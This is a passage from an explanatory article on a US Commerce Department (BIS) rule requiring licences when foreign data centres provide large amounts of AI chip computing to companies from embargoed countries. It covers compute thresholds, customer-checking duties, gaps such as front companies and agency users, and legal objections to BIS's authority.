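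According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access of all such companies at a data centre, so two Chinese customers with 400 Nvidia H100 chips each would together exceed the limit. BIS also adds up access across *linked data centres*, which share resources and workloads over a network and operate as one system. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by putting 500 chips in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia and letting a Chinese customer use them as a single cluster.

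The rule also applies to chips that are already in place. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 1,000 H100s for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, even if someone else imported them, and data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

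A supplier also has to consider who its customer's customers work for. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a law firm's note on a legal directory's website, the control covers, for example, a data centre that rents to an Indian company if the supplier knows that company is training a model for a Chinese one. It also covers a customer that supplies finished models to a Chinese company. Measuring this could be difficult, because a company that sells model access may use the same chips to serve thousands of customers in many countries.

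A data centre needs no licence to provide any amount of computing for a *commercial recommender system*, which ranks or suggests products, services or content, as online shops and social networks do. The system must do nothing else, and it can't include a model that generates text, images or software. BIS says recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Megaspeed brought its chips into Malaysia and Indonesia. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval.

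### How much computing fits below the threshold

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates how much hardware would exceed the threshold.

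| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An installation of 758 H100s is small by the standards of AI companies. With servers and cooling, it needs roughly a megawatt of power, well below the 10 megawatts at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to look more closely. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

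To find out how much work these chips can do, divide the threshold by 16 bits. This gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second for any chip that reaches its TPP rating at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation for a year of 31,536,000 seconds:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

A company that stayed at the limit would perform close to 10^25 operations a year. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the amount at which the abandoned 2024 draft would have required a report on a training run. The limit is therefore low enough to obstruct the training of the largest models, which BIS gives as the rule's main purpose.

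The limit is far too high to obstruct most intelligence analysis. By the earlier rule of thumb, a year of computing at the limit would let a model with 100 billion parameters process 4.7 × 10^13 tokens, or about 35 trillion words. That is enough for almost two billion 50-word messages a day.

A two-minute phone call at 150 words a minute contains 300 words, so the model could read the transcripts of about 13 million such calls an hour. The actual number could be lower, because chips are usually less busy during inference and a model that reasons at length before answering needs more computing for each call. But even a tenth of 13 million would exceed the "million calls an hour" that sources said Israel's Unit 8200 aimed to store. Israel is not one of the embargoed countries and is mentioned only for scale. Turning the speech into text would take additional computing, and analysing live video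 from thousands of cameras might take much more.

An agency could also adapt an existing model while staying below the threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Adapting a 100-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of intercepted messages would therefore take about 6 × 10^20 operations, which the same chips could perform in just over half an hour.

At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, 758 H100s would cost about $33 million a year, which many national intelligence services could afford. A service that needed more could split its inference among unconnected providers. Renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers would give it 7,000 chips, and no provider would exceed the limit unless it had other Chinese customers.

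### Who has to check whom

The licence requirement depends on the EAR's knowledge standard, but a supplier can no longer wait until something looks suspicious before making enquiries. BIS expects the supplier to obtain, and be able to produce, information about the data centre's own KYC checks. The information must show whether people or organisations in embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

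If a data centre's operator refuses to answer or is unable to, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier can overcome the presumption by resolving the doubt before shipping the chips, for example with evidence from another source. This gives honest operators a strong reason to keep good records, because they may otherwise be unable to buy chips. However, an operator can supply false records, and the supplier then has to judge whether they are plausible.

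The rule creates several kinds of record:

| Record | Who prepares it | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Data centre | Whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer | The supplier, which must be able to produce it for BIS |
| Notice with chips shipped without a licence | Supplier | A warning that later use above the threshold needs a licence, and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance | The buyer |
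| Monthly report on US-owned buyers in the five countries | Supplier | Parties and their ultimate parents, destination, any additional end users, product, TPP, quantity and date | BIS |
| Recommender report | Company using the exception | Name of the Chinese or other embargoed-country company, TPP provided and checks made | BIS |

The notices make it harder for a data centre to claim later that it didn't know the rules, but they don't give BIS any information by themselves. The seller must keep a record of the notices. Suppliers must file the monthly reports by the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These reports show where chips went and who owns the company that received them. They would list an American cloud company in Singapore, but might not list the people who rent its chips.

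Apart from licence applications, the recommender report is the only document in the table that automatically gives BIS both an embargoed-country customer's name and the amount of computing it uses. The report describes work that BIS considers harmless, and the data centre may have to rely on the customer's word that the work is a recommender system. A program that predicts which videos people will watch could also help a security service find people who share an unusual interest. Using it that way would forfeit the exception, but the provider would probably see no change in the chips' activity.

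The customer checks could have a larger effect on what chip makers know, because anyone who sells to a foreign data centre must now learn something about its customers. An allied defence ministry that rents computing there may worry that the supplier might want to see its name to rule out a Chinese connection. Data centres could reduce the problem by reporting the results of their checks without a full customer list, if BIS accepts that.

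### Whether the rule covers security agencies

The licence requirement applies to computing for "companies". A ministry, an army or a police force is not normally a company, so the text may not cover an agency that rents chips in its own name. Law firms describe the rule more broadly. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to any "entity", and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes entities that individuals in embargoed countries own or control.

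BIS may well intend "companies" to include agencies, since it would be strange to restrict a Chinese games company but not the Chinese army. But the rule uses "persons" when it describes ownership checks, and in the EAR that word includes governments and their departments. A provider could argue that the drafters would have used "persons" in the licence requirement too if they had meant it to cover governments.

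An agency that rented chips openly would still come under the older rules on military and military-intelligence users. Those rules have no computing threshold, but BIS's May 2025 guidance on rented computing covers only training. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that, under the guidance, a foreign company could also be added to the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese organisation if the model could support military intelligence.

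The word "companies" matters less if the agency uses a contractor. The state-owned arms maker Norinco is a company, and so is the private technology firm that OpenAI suspected of working for Chinese provincial governments. Above the threshold, a data centre needs a licence to serve either, whatever they plan to do. In this respect the new rule is easier to apply than the military-intelligence rule, because a supplier has to establish where the customer is headquartered, not prove that the customer works for an army.

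The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review's article on the "new toaster" points out that the EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, and that chips in an American data centre have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24. The failed 2024 draft instead left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. American investigators can more easily obtain records from a company in Virginia than from one in Jakarta, but they need a reason to ask, and the provider still has no general duty to verify its foreign customers' identities.

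A contractor with hidden state links is the hardest case. Suppose a Chinese intelligence service pays a Singaporean to set up a company, which rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. The company's headquarters and registered owner are in Singapore, so the data centre operator's first check finds nothing. The operator then has to find out who controls the company. The company will not volunteer this, but the source of its money, a guarantee from a Chinese firm, or a former employee might reveal it.

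Megaspeed would also have been difficult to classify. Even if a supplier had looked past its Singaporean owner and found Alice Huang, the ownership checks concern people located in an embargoed country and might not cover someone who acts for a Chinese agency while living in Singapore. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing. That is a better question, but the provider needs evidence from outside the customer's paperwork to answer it.

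The US government can supply some of that evidence. If intelligence officers discover who is behind a customer, BIS can send the supplier an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence from then on. It used such a letter against Anthropic in June. BIS does not have to explain in the letter how the officers found out. But it can do this only after someone has identified the data centre or customer as a risk.

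Another measure against hidden owners is suspended. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by them, then suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The data-centre rule already covers a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China, but only above its threshold. The suspended measure would have no such threshold, so it could affect smaller purchases by subsidiaries of listed defence companies. A front company owned by a trusted individual could avoid both.

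BIS has also tried to control remote access to chips inside China. Its licence terms, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), require Chinese buyers to use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a chip involves no shipment, and BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale therefore thinks the new rule appears to claim a broader power to regulate services that one foreign company provides to another.

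BIS's best answer is that it is still regulating the hardware. The EAR already defined an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user. Few people would say that BIS loses control over chips bought for a bank and then used for a missile programme because the chips stay in the same room. On this view, renting the chips to a Chinese company is a new use of a controlled item. But cloud customers change every hour, and BIS had not previously treated each change as a transfer of the machine.

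Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would explicitly let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of technologies, including AI chips, through cloud services. The bill has some support from both parties but has not become law. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a new law. But an agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it already claims, in order to discourage lawsuits. Still, a data-centre operator that challenged the rule would certainly ask why BIS had wanted the bill.

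BIS also says that some remote access was already illegal. Since October 2023 its rules had required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this included chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing. It urges companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

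This interpretation is most convincing when someone builds a data centre for a single Chinese customer, because the purchase of the chips would clearly be for that customer's benefit even though the owner might hold the title. It is less convincing for a shared data centre where a Chinese company's share rose from 45% to 55%. The 2023 text also did not state that "for an entity" included renting. The National Law Review's article mocks BIS for announcing that a ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

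A company that believed the older advice must now decide whether to report itself to BIS. Reporting would give BIS evidence of a possible violation, and the fine could be twice the value of the chips. If the company says nothing, BIS may find out from a supplier or former employee and count the silence against it. The reports could help investigators because they might reveal large rentals from before the new rule.

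WilmerHale identifies another weakness in how BIS treats existing customers. BIS tells data centres that already serve companies from embargoed countries on a large scale to get a licence if they want to continue, but does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that imported its chips lawfully and has not changed their use since could argue that no export or transfer is taking place. BIS can still restrict that operator's future chip purchases.

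### Objections and BIS's answers

WilmerHale, a law firm that advises chip and cloud companies, calls the threshold notably low and expects more companies to exceed it than would have exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's limit. It adds that BIS does not define "remote access" or what counts as a "significant" amount of computing for existing services, though by "significant" BIS seems to mean the same 12,000,000 TPP.

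BIS responds to the first complaint by saying that exceeding the limit does not bring an automatic ban, because it will review each application individually. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) considers it good news for data centres in allied countries that they can still buy American chips. But an operator that loses a customer while it waits for a decision may see little difference between a delay and a ban. A higher limit would reduce the number of applications, but it would also let more computing through without review.

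Suppliers may also object that they have no right to inspect the records their customers keep on their own customers. BIS requires suppliers to ask about ownership because companies could otherwise avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed's separation from its Chinese parent showed that this risk is real. But the requirement leaves a server maker to judge whether ownership records from several countries are true, and the server maker faces a presumption against it if a data centre fails to reply.

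The exemption for American companies in the five countries addresses the concern that the rule would stop American cloud providers from expanding in Southeast Asia, but in doing so it puts their local competitors at a disadvantage. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American-owned data centre in the same country can receive if it files a monthly report. Both remain subject to the limit on serving companies from embargoed countries. Favouring American owners may make enforcement easier, because BIS can reach their headquarters in the United States, but BIS still cannot tell from ownership who is using either company's chips.

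BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower status under US export controls. To avoid these penalties, a government may start asking its data centres about their customers, which could produce better information than a supplier's questionnaire. The government might also object to American officials deciding which companies its data centres may serve.

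### The deadlines in early 2027

If a shipment was already on its way on 19 November, the supplier may complete it under the previous rules within 30 days. The public can comment on the new rule until 18 January 2027. The National Law Review's guide to the new controls gives 19 January, perhaps because the 18th is a public holiday. BIS can amend the rule in response to comments, but companies must comply in the meantime.

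Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold amount to companies from embargoed countries have until 17 February to obtain a licence. Applying by then may not be enough, since BIS requires the licence itself. The applications could give BIS its first systematic list of large Chinese customers in foreign data centres, but an agency's front company will be on it only if the operator has discovered the connection and chosen to declare it.
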